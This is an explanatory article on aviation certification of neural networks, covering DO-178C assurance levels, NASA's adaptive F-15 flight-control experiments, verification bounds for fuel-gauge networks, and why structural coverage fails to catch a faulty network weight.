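# Why aviation still lacks mature methods for assessing neural networks in aircraft

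## How aircraft systems are approved

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers have flown neural networks in research aircraft since the 1990s, and companies now want to install them in ordinary aircraft for tasks such as finding a runway or spotting other traffic in a camera image. Before an airliner may carry passengers, a regulator has to accept that its equipment is safe. Regulators and industry agreed long ago on how to show this for conventional software, but not for neural networks. The main standard meant for this purpose, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in early December 2026.

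The two most important regulators here are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They have harmonised most of their rules for large aircraft, so the procedure below applies to both, with small differences.

### What the regulator approves

A type certificate approves the design of a whole aircraft, engine or propeller. A supplemental type certificate approves a change to a design that already has one, and the applicant is often a company other than the original manufacturer, such as a firm putting a new display into an old business jet. Individual pieces of equipment can receive a technical standard order (TSO) authorisation. The FAA writes a minimum performance standard for a kind of equipment, such as a transponder, and authorises makers whose product meets it. EASA's equivalent is the ETSO. The authorisation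 covers the equipment and its manufacture, but installing it in an aircraft requires further approval.

The FAA does not certify software on its own. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that the FAA evaluates the complete aircraft or engine because experience has shown that many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems, often after something else has failed. A company therefore cannot have a neural network certified once and then sell it for use in any aircraft. It needs a safety argument for the network in a specific aircraft. If the original manufacturer will not share its proprietary data, a company seeking a supplemental certificate to modify an existing aircraft may have to recreate the safety assessment for every part the change affects.

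At the start of a project, the regulator consults the applicant and sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules that apply plus any special conditions. A special condition is a safety requirement added for a feature that the existing rules do not cover. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, a method of showing that the design meets a rule, which the regulator must accept. Rules tend to be short and general, and most of the engineering detail is in the means of compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on the safety of equipment in large aeroplanes, describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting one such rule. When a design raises a question that no published guidance answers, the FAA settles it with that applicant in an issue paper, and EASA does so in a certification review item (CRI).

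### From hazard to assurance level

An aircraft system might use a forward-facing camera and a computer to detect a vehicle or another aircraft standing on the runway and warn pilots on final approach with a voice alert. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the function does, identify how it could go wrong, and grade the effects. How the computer works internally does not matter at this stage. The FAA gives the example of predictive windshear systems, whose software may be complex but whose failures fall into three categories: false alerts, misleading information, and loss of the prediction. The runway alert can fail in the same ways. It can sound when the runway is clear, direct the crew's attention to the wrong runway, or fail to sound when the runway is blocked.

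The grade then sets how often the failure may happen and the development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorous the developer has to be. The last column below shows the number of objectives in DO-178C, the software standard, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
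|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | 10⁻³ (one in 1,000), no calculation required | D | 26 |
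| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | None |

The FAA's circular does not assign the runway alert a class, so any classification here is an illustration. If the alert fails to sound, the pilots lose a safety net, but they can still look out of the window and the control tower still keeps traffic apart. The nearest guidance covers systems without a backup that protect against an outside event, such as a fire detector in the cargo hold. For these, the FAA wants any single failure that removes the protection to meet the criteria for a major failure condition. False alarms need their own assessment, because breaking off a landing unnecessarily adds to the crew's workload, and a crew that has heard many false alarms may ignore a real one. Major is a reasonable classification for the whole function, which makes it Level C.

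That grade depends on how the technology is used, not on the technology itself. If an airline wanted to land in fog with the alert as its only check that the runway was clear, a missed alert could lead to a collision, and the same box would need Level A. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) show this in *ML meets aerospace* with a real neural network that uses electrical measurements to identify the type of lamp plugged into an aircraft's computer. If the network detects nothing, the failure has no consequence in the cabin lighting, because the emergency lights still work, but it is hazardous in the emergency lighting. If the network mistakes another device for a lamp and drives current through it, it could start a fire, which they grade as catastrophic.

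The required level also depends on the size of the aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) suggests that Level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

The figure of one in a billion looks like the product of precise science. It is in fact a piece of rough budgeting from the 1960s, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. British officials certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure, and shared the budget out equally:

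10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Regulators have kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft built to it have proved acceptably safe. They treat it as an aid to judgement. An applicant who calculates 10⁻⁹ still does not comply if experience suggests that the failure can happen, or if a single failure could cause the catastrophe.

For hardware, designers can reach the required failure rate by duplicating parts and keeping them apart. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021) puts a realistic failure rate for electronic hardware at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is ten thousand times too high for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. If two channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰, which is low enough.

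Four documents guide the work from there, all of them industry standards that the regulators recognise:

- ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. Engineers use it to turn "warn of a blocked runway" into requirements they can check (how large an obstacle, at what distance, in what light, within how many seconds), and to hand those requirements down to individual items of software and hardware.
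- ARP4761A covers the safety assessment. It contains the methods for the hazard assessment and for tracing how combinations of failures could produce each hazard.
- DO-178C, which EASA knows as ED-12C, covers the software.
- DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware, such as a custom chip that processes the camera image.

As the FAA's *AC 20-115D* sets out, DO-178C defines objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that shows the developer has met them. The European equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, calls for the applicant to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. For the runway alert, there are 62. The team writes software requirements and shows that they follow from the system requirements, then writes code and shows which requirement each part serves. It derives tests from the requirements,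 runs them, and measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code and its decision logic the tests have exercised. Some objectives must be checked by someone outside the development team, and higher levels require this for more objectives. In the United States, engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the companies do much of the oversight, and they review the work at set stages throughout development.

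### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Hardware fails at random as parts wear out or connections corrode, and engineers can count how often. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes that are in every copy from the first day and appear whenever the triggering input occurs. Adding a second computer does not protect against these mistakes if it runs the same program. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes a warning in DO-178C that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error in the way they quantify random hardware failures.

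Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, because that would take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* puts the practical limit of statistical testing at about one failure in 10,000 demands. It is also impossible to test every input to a complex system. Regulators therefore accept development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Regulators ask for more of this work when the possible outcome of a failure is worse.

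There is a gap in the logic here, and Rushby calls it a conundrum. The safety targets are probabilities, while the DO-178C objectives concern correctness. Why should nine more objectives turn software fit for a 10⁻⁵ function into software fit for a 10⁻⁹ function? His own answer starts from the chance that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Then

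P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

More assurance work plausibly lowers the first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to 1 by assuming that any flaw will eventually cause a failure, so the first factor alone has to be low enough to meet the safety target. Rushby doubts that it is as low as the official numbers imply. Judging from in-flight incidents, he thought in 2011 that recent software might be failing at 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If ordinary flight and system testing already holds the second factor below 10⁻³, Level A work may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000. These are one expert's estimates, but no one has produced better-founded ones.

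The service record is nevertheless very good. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), which covers the previous edition of the standard, counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found that investigators had attributed no loss of a passenger-carrying aircraft to software failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) repeats the claim for commercial aircraft today. The claim depends on a narrow reading of "software failure". In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down on a faulty sensor reading, as its specification required. Rushby had found the same pattern in lesser incidents, essentially all of which came from bad requirements and none from a programming error. DO-178 seems to be good at ensuring that code meets its requirements. It is much weaker at protecting against wrong requirements, which matters for neural networks because nobody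 writes their detailed requirements.

### Neural networks, frozen and adaptive

Suppose the developer of the runway alert decides that no engineer can write rules for recognising a fuel truck in every light and at every angle, and uses a neural network. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

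output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The first layer receives the brightness of the pixels. The last layer outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "runway blocked", and the alert sounds when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system detects more trucks but also produces more false alarms.

Developers set a network's weights by training it, not by choosing them by hand. They collect many images, each labeled with the right answer, and a training program feeds them through the network in batches. After each batch, the program measures how far the scores were from the labels and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. This is supervised learning, the kind most proposals for aircraft use. Later, during inference, the trained network receives a new image and computes a score. For aircraft, training normally happens on the ground,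 months earlier, and only inference happens in flight.

A frozen network has weights that the developer fixes before installation and that do not change in service. An adaptive network keeps changing its weights during flight. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, respectively. On suitable hardware, a frozen network gives the same output for the same input every time, as The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, notes in its glossary. The developer can test it and treat a retrained version as a new product that has to pass again. Because an adaptive network keeps changing after it is tested, its developer would have to assure the learning process itself, which the FAA regards as a research topic that may need new regulations. The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page about machine learning that assurance of systems that keep improving in service "cannot rely on traditional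 aviation design assurance".

Frozen networks are likely to reach aircraft first, and the FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for them. Those rules still require a system to perform its intended function and its failures to be rare enough for their severity. But the agency finds the guidance under the rules inadequate, and writes in its roadmap that the industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". In the runway alert example, the frozen network can miss a truck even though no part has broken and the code has carried out every multiplication correctly. The system can therefore pass the hardware calculation and meet the software objectives but still fail to perform its function.

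### What "mature" means

A mature method for assessing neural networks would have published criteria, so that a company could find out what evidence the regulator wants and what thresholds apply before spending its money. It would also be repeatable. Two competent teams given the same network and data should reach similar conclusions, and a regulator should be able to check how they got there. Finally, it would have a record of approvals, with enough hours in service to show whether the criteria were adequate.

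For a major failure condition, the FAA will usually accept a design review plus satisfactory service history if a similar system already flies in other aircraft and its failure would have the same effects. The first neural network of its kind has no such history, so its developer has to make the full case for approval.

DO-178 meets this test, but took time to do so. The first edition appeared in 1982 and was revised in 1985 and 1992, and work on DO-178C lasted from 2005 until the end of 2011. Even so, *The Efficacy of DO-178B* found no public evidence of the defect rate Level A software achieves, or of any difference between the levels. The test of maturity therefore cannot include a proven failure rate, since conventional software has never had one.

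## Neural networks in aircraft from the 1990s to 2018

A neural network helped fly a NASA fighter in 1999, but in 2018 regulators still had no standard comparable to DO-178 for neural networks.

Most of the work described here came from NASA and Simmonds Precision Products, an American maker of aircraft fuel gauges. NASA put neural networks into the flight controls of an F-15, and its most ambitious version kept learning during flight. Simmonds looked for a way to check a small frozen network that would replace a table of numbers. The networks were very small by present standards, and none had to interpret camera images.

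### The F-15 and its first network

In 1984 the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber after its wings changed angle without a matching transfer of fuel, which left the aircraft too unstable for its control system to handle. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the crash as an example of the sudden changes that NASA wanted a flight control system to withstand. A neural network would learn how the damaged aircraft behaved and adjust the controls so that the pilot could still land. NASA also wanted to find out how to verify such software, according to its *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002).

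The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small extra control surfaces ahead of the wings. Computers moved all its control surfaces, with no mechanical link to the pilot's stick. To do this well, a computer needs to know how strongly the aircraft will react. Engineers express that in numbers called stability and control derivatives. For small changes in pitch,

change in pitching moment = Cα × change in angle of attack + Cδ × change in tail angle,

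where Cα and Cδ are two of the derivatives. They vary with speed and attitude, so engineers usually measure them in a wind tunnel and store them in large tables.

NASA's first network replaced those tables and used much less memory. Engineers trained it on the ground and froze it. In flight it received the Mach number, the angles of the airflow and the positions of the control surfaces, and it supplied the derivatives to a conventional controller. NASA flew it 15 times in 1999, at up to Mach 1.4. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, listed the flight qualification of a neural-network control system and Level 1 handling qualities, the best grade, among the results.

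Williams-Hayes later reported in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (2004) that the network had been trained on aerodynamic data for an F-15 with square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. The team discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft had handled poorly in pitch. Neither a review of the code nor a comparison of the network with its training data would have revealed the error, because the network reproduced the data as intended and the error was in the data.

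When NASA revived the programme in 2001, the team left the error in place to see whether a learning system could find it. They added an algorithm that estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's actual motion, and a second network that learned how these estimates differed from the first network's values. This combination ran in flight in the summer of 2003, but the team only recorded its output and did not let it influence the controls.

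In two 15-second test manoeuvres, the algorithm found an error in Cα, estimating corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024, a change of more than half. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections for pitch into a simulator, the predicted handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1. Other estimates agreed less well between the two manoeuvres, and one differed by a factor of two. The team had also halved the number of derivatives it estimated, from 26 to 13. Pilots tend to move several control surfaces together, which makes it hard to tell which surface caused which effect.

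### A network that learned in flight

The version that NASA flew in 2006 was an adaptive network connected to the controls. It did not try to work out what had changed in the aircraft. It reacted to errors in the aircraft's response, in four steps:

1. The pilot moves the stick, and a reference model calculates how an ideal aircraft would respond.
2. The controller uses a simplified model of the real aircraft to work out which surface movements should produce that response.
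3. Conventional feedback corrects the difference between the ideal and the actual response.
4. Three networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, add a further correction if large errors remain.

Each network computed a weighted sum of its inputs, such as the commanded acceleration or the angle of attack. The weights changed up to 80 times a second according to the rule

rate of change of w = −G × (Z × b + L × |Z| × w),

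where w is a weight, b is its input and Z is the error signal. G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weights back towards zero so that they do not grow without limit. The three networks had only 23 weights between them.

To restrain the network, the engineers capped the size of its weights and gave each input a dead zone, a range of small errors that the network ignored. They set the size of the dead zones by flying a healthy aircraft in the simulator and adding 20 percent to the errors they saw.

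*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, also cites a mathematical proof as a guarantee that the errors and weights in this type of controller stay within bounds. A bounded error can still be large enough to make an aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly, so the proof did not show that the system was fit for use.

### How NASA limited the network

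The network ran on a single computer with no backup, while the normal flight controls ran on four. NASA therefore assumed that the network could fail at any time. The worst case was a hardover, in which it suddenly commands a large movement and holds it.

The original protection was a set of limits on speed, altitude, attitude and acceleration. If the aircraft exceeded any of them, it reverted to its normal controls. This protection reacted far too slowly in simulation. When Larson and colleagues inserted a nose-up hardover, it switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the protection never activated.

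Their solution was a runtime monitor called the floating limiter, which put a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window the command could change at any speed, and the window drifted slowly to stay centred on it. If the command reached the edge, the limiter slowed it down, stopped the learning and started a timer. After 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the normal controls took over. With the limiter, the same simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

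*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes NASA's other precautions with the network. The team tested only a small subset of the system's approximately 450 configurations. Engaging the network with a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room had to clear and confirm each selection. The team dropped plans for supersonic flights because of design difficulties and limited resources. The pilots rated the 2006 network at only one speed and altitude.

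The software went through a fairly conventional process. Engineers wrote requirements, gave each one a pass-or-fail test, and checked that the design model, the generated code and the flight computer produced matching output. This work established that the computer ran the learning rule correctly, but only flying could show whether the rule improved the aircraft.

### What the flights found

NASA simulated two kinds of damage. In one, the computers froze the left half of the horizontal tail, which on this aircraft controls both pitch and roll. When the pilot pulled the stick back, the nose rose with half the expected force and the aircraft also rolled. Two pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating below 4 counts as Level 1.

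Pilots rated the fine part of this task slightly worse with the network than without it, giving average ratings of 5 and 4. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report these results in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, but add that a firm conclusion would need more ratings. The pilots generally found the aircraft more responsive in pitch with the network. However, one pilot experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep the motion going, and he rated the sideways handling 7.

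The comparison had another weakness, because the pilots were adapting too. On his first attempt with the frozen tail and no network, one pilot gave ratings of 6 and 5 for the two parts of the task. On a later flight he gave the same failure a 3 for both. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, which left the network with less to improve.

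They then traced the oscillation to particular weights. One weight in the pitch network, which fed rolling motion into the pitch command, had grown large. When they set it to zero in a model of the aircraft, the roll response returned to normal, but the aircraft pitched more when the pilot only wanted to roll. Increasing a weight in the roll network also fixed the problem, with no apparent drawback. The system had not increased that weight itself because the roll errors never left the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but might have made it too sensitive.

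This is an unusually complete explanation of a network's failure. It was possible because the network had only 23 weights, each with a physical meaning.

Results were better for the other kind of simulated damage. Engineers changed how the canards responded to the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth measured how much the control loop's gain (its strength of response) could fall, and how much its lag could increase, before the aircraft became unstable. In the table, a more negative setting means worse damage.

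| Canard setting | Tolerable loss of gain, without network | With network | Tolerable lag, without network | With network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |

With the worst damage in the table, the network almost tripled the tolerable lag, but its weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the weights changed again, and one reached its limit. The loop's gain kept rising, which could eventually have made the aircraft's structure vibrate. The controller did not measure its own stability margin, so it would have reacted only after oscillations had begun.

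To calculate the figures above, Bosworth had to fix the network's weights at their average values during the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Strictly, the figures describe the aircraft only at that moment, because the weights and margins changed with further manoeuvring. This is probably the programme's most awkward result for anyone who has to approve such a system.

Burken and colleagues redesigned the network. They found that one of its inputs came from almost the same error signal that drove the learning, so that input's weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of four to five computing steps, about a twentieth of a second, made this worse. They removed the input, replaced the many separate dead zones with one for each axis, slowed the learning and added a term that made the weights decay. When control surfaces were frozen, the aircraft performed clearly better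 with the new network than with the old one or with none.

Adaptive control could help, but it took a great deal of tuning, which Bomben and colleagues admit "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure." The floating limiter also needed extensive tuning. Larson and colleagues could give it different settings for different failures because they chose the failure before each test, but an airline pilot would not have settings prepared for a jammed tail. The system also had no backup computer, and Bosworth later listed adaptive control on several redundant processors as future research for another NASA aircraft, an F/A-18.

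### Fuel gauges and a bound on the error

Measuring an aircraft's fuel is difficult because the tanks in a wing have irregular shapes and the fuel moves whenever the aircraft pitches, rolls or accelerates. A gauge has to infer the mass of fuel from pressure and other readings. Engineers can calculate the readings that a known amount of fuel would produce, so they can generate as many training examples for a neural network as they need. Fast movement remained a difficulty, because a single set of readings does not always determine how much fuel there is. The patent *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network* addresses this problem.

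Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at Simmonds, worked on getting such a network approved. In his 1999 patent application, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, he argued that people confuse a network's training, which can be unpredictable, with its use. Once frozen, the network is as predictable as a look-up table. If regulators can accept the table, he reasoned, they should also be able to accept a network proven to stay close to it everywhere.

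Zakrzewski's *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001) outlines the proof. It has three steps:

1. Cover the whole permitted range of inputs with an evenly spaced grid, and calculate the difference between network and table at every grid point.
2. Work out the fastest rate at which each function can change. For the network, this follows from its weights.
3. Use these rates to limit how large the difference can become between grid points.

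With one input, the limit is easy to derive. Let e₁ and e₂ be the differences at two neighbouring grid points, h the distance between the points, and K the fastest rate at which the difference can grow. Moving inwards from either point, the difference can rise no faster than K, so its highest possible value is where the two rising lines meet:

largest difference ≤ (e₁ + e₂)/2 + K × h/2.

Suppose a fuel gauge is wrong by 20 kg at one pitch angle and by 30 kg at another 0.1 degrees away, and K is 400 kg per degree. At angles between these two, the error cannot exceed 25 + 20 = 45 kg. If that is too much, a finer grid gives a tighter limit. A similar calculation for the lowest value covers errors in the other direction. The patent also gives a more elaborate version that uses the slopes of both functions.

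This is a guarantee that covers even untested inputs. It has two weaknesses. The first is that the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 grid points for each input, three inputs need a million calculations and five need ten billion. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, acknowledged this growth and proposed random sampling, for which the number of calculations does not depend on the number of inputs. If a network fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that N random cases all pass is about e^(−pN). For p = 10⁻⁹ and N = 10¹⁰, that is about one in 22,000, so ten billion passes would be strong evidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion.

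Engineers cannot test a network for ten billion hours of flight, but they can run it ten billion times on a computer. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) reports six microseconds per query for a later fuel-gauge network. At that speed, ten billion queries would take about 17 hours, plus the time to simulate the tank. However, the paper points out that the samples have to follow the true distribution of conditions in service. If the assumed distribution is slightly wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

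The other weakness is that the reference itself may be wrong. Zakrzewski says that if the computer model of the fuel tank is inaccurate, the network will be inaccurate too. NASA had already encountered this problem with its F-15, whose first network could have passed a comparison with the square-nozzle data and still been wrong for the aircraft.

Sidrane and colleagues re-examined the fuel gauge with newer tools. They combined the network and a slightly loosened model of the tank into one optimisation problem and used a solver to search for the largest error. The calculation took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores. The worst-case error was 5 to 10 percent over most of the operating range, but the maximum was around 15 percent. Random sampling had missed the worst cases and found noticeably smaller errors. The method worked as intended, but few pilots would want a gauge that could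 be wrong by 15 percent. The method also allowed for only about 97 percent of the possible sensor noise, and it cannot handle networks with a million or more parameters.

Zakrzewski seems to have kept working on the subject. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products as secretary of the working group drafting ED-324. He is almost certainly the same man, because the name and company both match the patents.

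### Guidance before 2018

Researchers also tried to define what a safety case for a neural network should contain. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed four criteria. The network should represent the intended function correctly, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faults in its inputs, and never produce a hazardous output. These goals are sensible and would suit the runway alert described earlier, but they include no thresholds, such as how many missed trucks would violate the fourth criterion.

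*Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (2007), by Laura Pullum, Brian Taylor and Marjorie Darrah, is more procedural. It draws on work for NASA and goes through IEEE 1012, a general standard for checking software, explaining what each activity would mean for a neural network or another adaptive system.

Two later reports dealt with civil certification directly. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), which engineers at Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT wrote for NASA, traced the difficulty to certification's underlying assumption that developers specify and verify all of a system's behaviour before it enters service. The FAA's *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016) examined how such software could be verified under the existing standards. None of these four documents became an accepted means of compliance.

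### Why little of it carried over

Much of this work answered questions that do not apply to the first commercial products. The hard problems on the F-15 were whether the weights would settle, whether learning would cause an oscillation, and how fast a monitor had to react to a bad command. The first two do not arise with a frozen network. In *AFE 87* (2020), the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium whose machine learning project included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, also expected frozen networks to come first.

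The F-15's monitor remains more relevant today than its neural networks. AVSI thought that monitors could keep a system with a learned component safe if they detected and intercepted bad behaviour quickly enough. NASA's simulations had already shown the effects of monitors failing to do this in time.

Zakrzewski's work was closer to what industry needed, and the networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system later raised a similar problem because they also replace a large table. But his proof requires a trusted reference and a network with few inputs. A modest camera image has a million pixels, so even with only two brightness levels per pixel, a grid of all possible images would need 2^1,000,000 points. There is also no table that lists the correct answer for every possible picture of a runway. Developers have only labelled examples, so the argument depends on whether those examples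 are correct, sufficient and representative. The early work on small networks offered little help with that question, apart from what the F-15 project showed about the danger of wrong data.

Demand was also weak. In 2001 Zakrzewski wrote that neural networks' reputation for unpredictability had held back their use in safety-critical systems. Two decades later, Sidrane and colleagues wrote that certification requirements had still largely kept them off aircraft because good ways to verify their performance were lacking. AVSI searched the literature in 2020 and found a vast amount on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. The weak demand and the lack of assurance methods probably reinforced each other. Companies had little reason to propose a network that they did not know how to get approved, especially where a table already worked. Because few companies applied, regulators had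 few occasions to decide what evidence would be enough.

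## Why software tests and traceability say little about a neural network

Once installed, a frozen network is software, so a company that wants approval for one has to start from DO-178C. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87*, explain that the evidence required by the standard, including traced requirements and structural coverage, supports the claims that the software does what its designers intended and that it does nothing else. A company can produce much of the same paperwork for a neural network, but it doesn't support either claim very well.

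### From requirement to code

DO-178C separates high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. A high-level requirement for the runway alert might be to detect any vehicle more than two metres wide from 1,500 metres away. In a conventional program, the low-level requirements would specify how to find edges in the image, join them into shapes, and decide which shapes count as vehicles. Each of these leads to particular lines of code, so an engineer can trace forwards to check that no requirement was forgotten, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement and might do something unwanted.

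Nobody writes down how a neural network should recognise a vehicle. The code is a short series of multiplications and additions, and it is much the same whether the network looks for trucks or reads signs. The weights determine which it does. Engineers can print out every weight, but Redman and colleagues point out that the numbers do not describe the intended behaviour, and that tracing them back to requirements may be impossible. Luettig and colleagues suggest treating the training data as the low-level requirements. An engineer can then trace "detect vehicles in rain" to a folder of rainy images, but this does not show what the network does with those images.

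A frozen neural network always gives the same output for the same input, so *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is wrong about such networks when it attributes this gap partly to a lack of determinism. The difficulty is that no document explains why the weights should produce the right output.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, considered and rejected treating a network's weights as a parameter data item under DO-178C. A parameter data item is a file, such as a configuration table, that changes how software behaves without changing its code. The developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is practical for a small table but not for a large network. Putting the network on a custom chip does not help, because the same problems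 return in the code that describes the chip.

### Reading the design

Reviewers also read the low-level requirements to check that they are accurate and consistent. NASA's engineers could do something like this with the 23 weights of the F-15's adaptive network, but a network that interprets camera images usually has millions of weights.

Developers can shrink a network by pruning it, which means deleting the weights that contribute least. Redman and colleagues compare pruning to deleting dead code from a program, and report that developers often remove more than 90 percent of a network with little loss of performance. Pruning leaves less to review, but the remaining weights are no easier to understand.

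Recent AI models can interpret some weights that people cannot. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a network with 253 parameters for steering a tractor. Both models correctly determined whether an input pushed a hidden unit up or down in 89 of 96 cases. But when the researchers asked about the parameters one at a time, Astra declined to judge 252 of the 253, because the effect of a single weight on the tractor depends on everything else in the control loop. When the problem was limited to small deviations from straight driving, the models gave an answer for all but five parameters, which have no effect in that case.

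Larger networks are harder for an AI to review. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a language model examining image classifiers. In one session, by the model's own account, it followed only 7 of the 77 channels in a layer through to the output. In another, it mistook a network trained on satellite photographs for one that recognises animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog". An AI reviewer might soon be useful for a network the size of the tractor's, but one that makes such errors is not yet ready to approve a network for a runway camera.

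### Full coverage of a faulty network

Structural coverage is supposed to reveal what the other checks have missed. DO-178C uses three measures:

- Statement coverage, required from Level C upwards, means that the tests have run every statement.
- Decision coverage, required from Level B, means that every decision in the code has come out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), required at Level A, looks inside each decision. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) defines a condition as a true-or-false expression that contains no "and" or "or". The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

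A toy version of the runway alert shows how these work. It receives two numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one for the brightness of a patch of runway and one for the pavement around it. It should sound when they differ by more than 0.3 in either direction, because a truck can be paler or darker than the runway. A programmer could write this in one line:

```
alert = (patch - around > 0.3) or (around - patch > 0.3)
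```

MC/DC requires three tests here, one with a pale object, one with a dark object, and one with an empty runway. If the developer forgets to test a dark truck, the second condition is never true and the coverage report shows that it isn't fully covered.

A neural network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output can do the same job:

```
h1    = max(0,  1.0*patch - 1.0*around)
h2    = max(0, -1.0*patch + 1.0*around)
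score = 1.0*h1 + 1.0*h2
alert = score > 0.3
```

The first hidden unit responds to pale objects and the second to dark ones. Any single test runs all four lines, so one test gives full statement coverage. If we run two tests, a pale truck and an empty runway, the alert is true in one and false in the other. The two tests also exercise both outcomes of the comparison inside each "max". Since no decision has more than one condition, they achieve full MC/DC, which is the Level A standard.

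Now suppose the last weight, which multiplies h2, is 0.2 instead of 1.0.

| Input | Patch | Around | h1 | h2 | Original score | Score with changed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale truck (test 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7, alert | 0.7, alert |
| Empty runway (test 2) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1, silent | 0.02, silent |
| Dark truck (not tested) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7, alert | 0.14, silent |

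Both tests still pass and coverage is still 100 percent, but the alert can no longer detect dark trucks. Even a black object on white concrete would score only 0.2.

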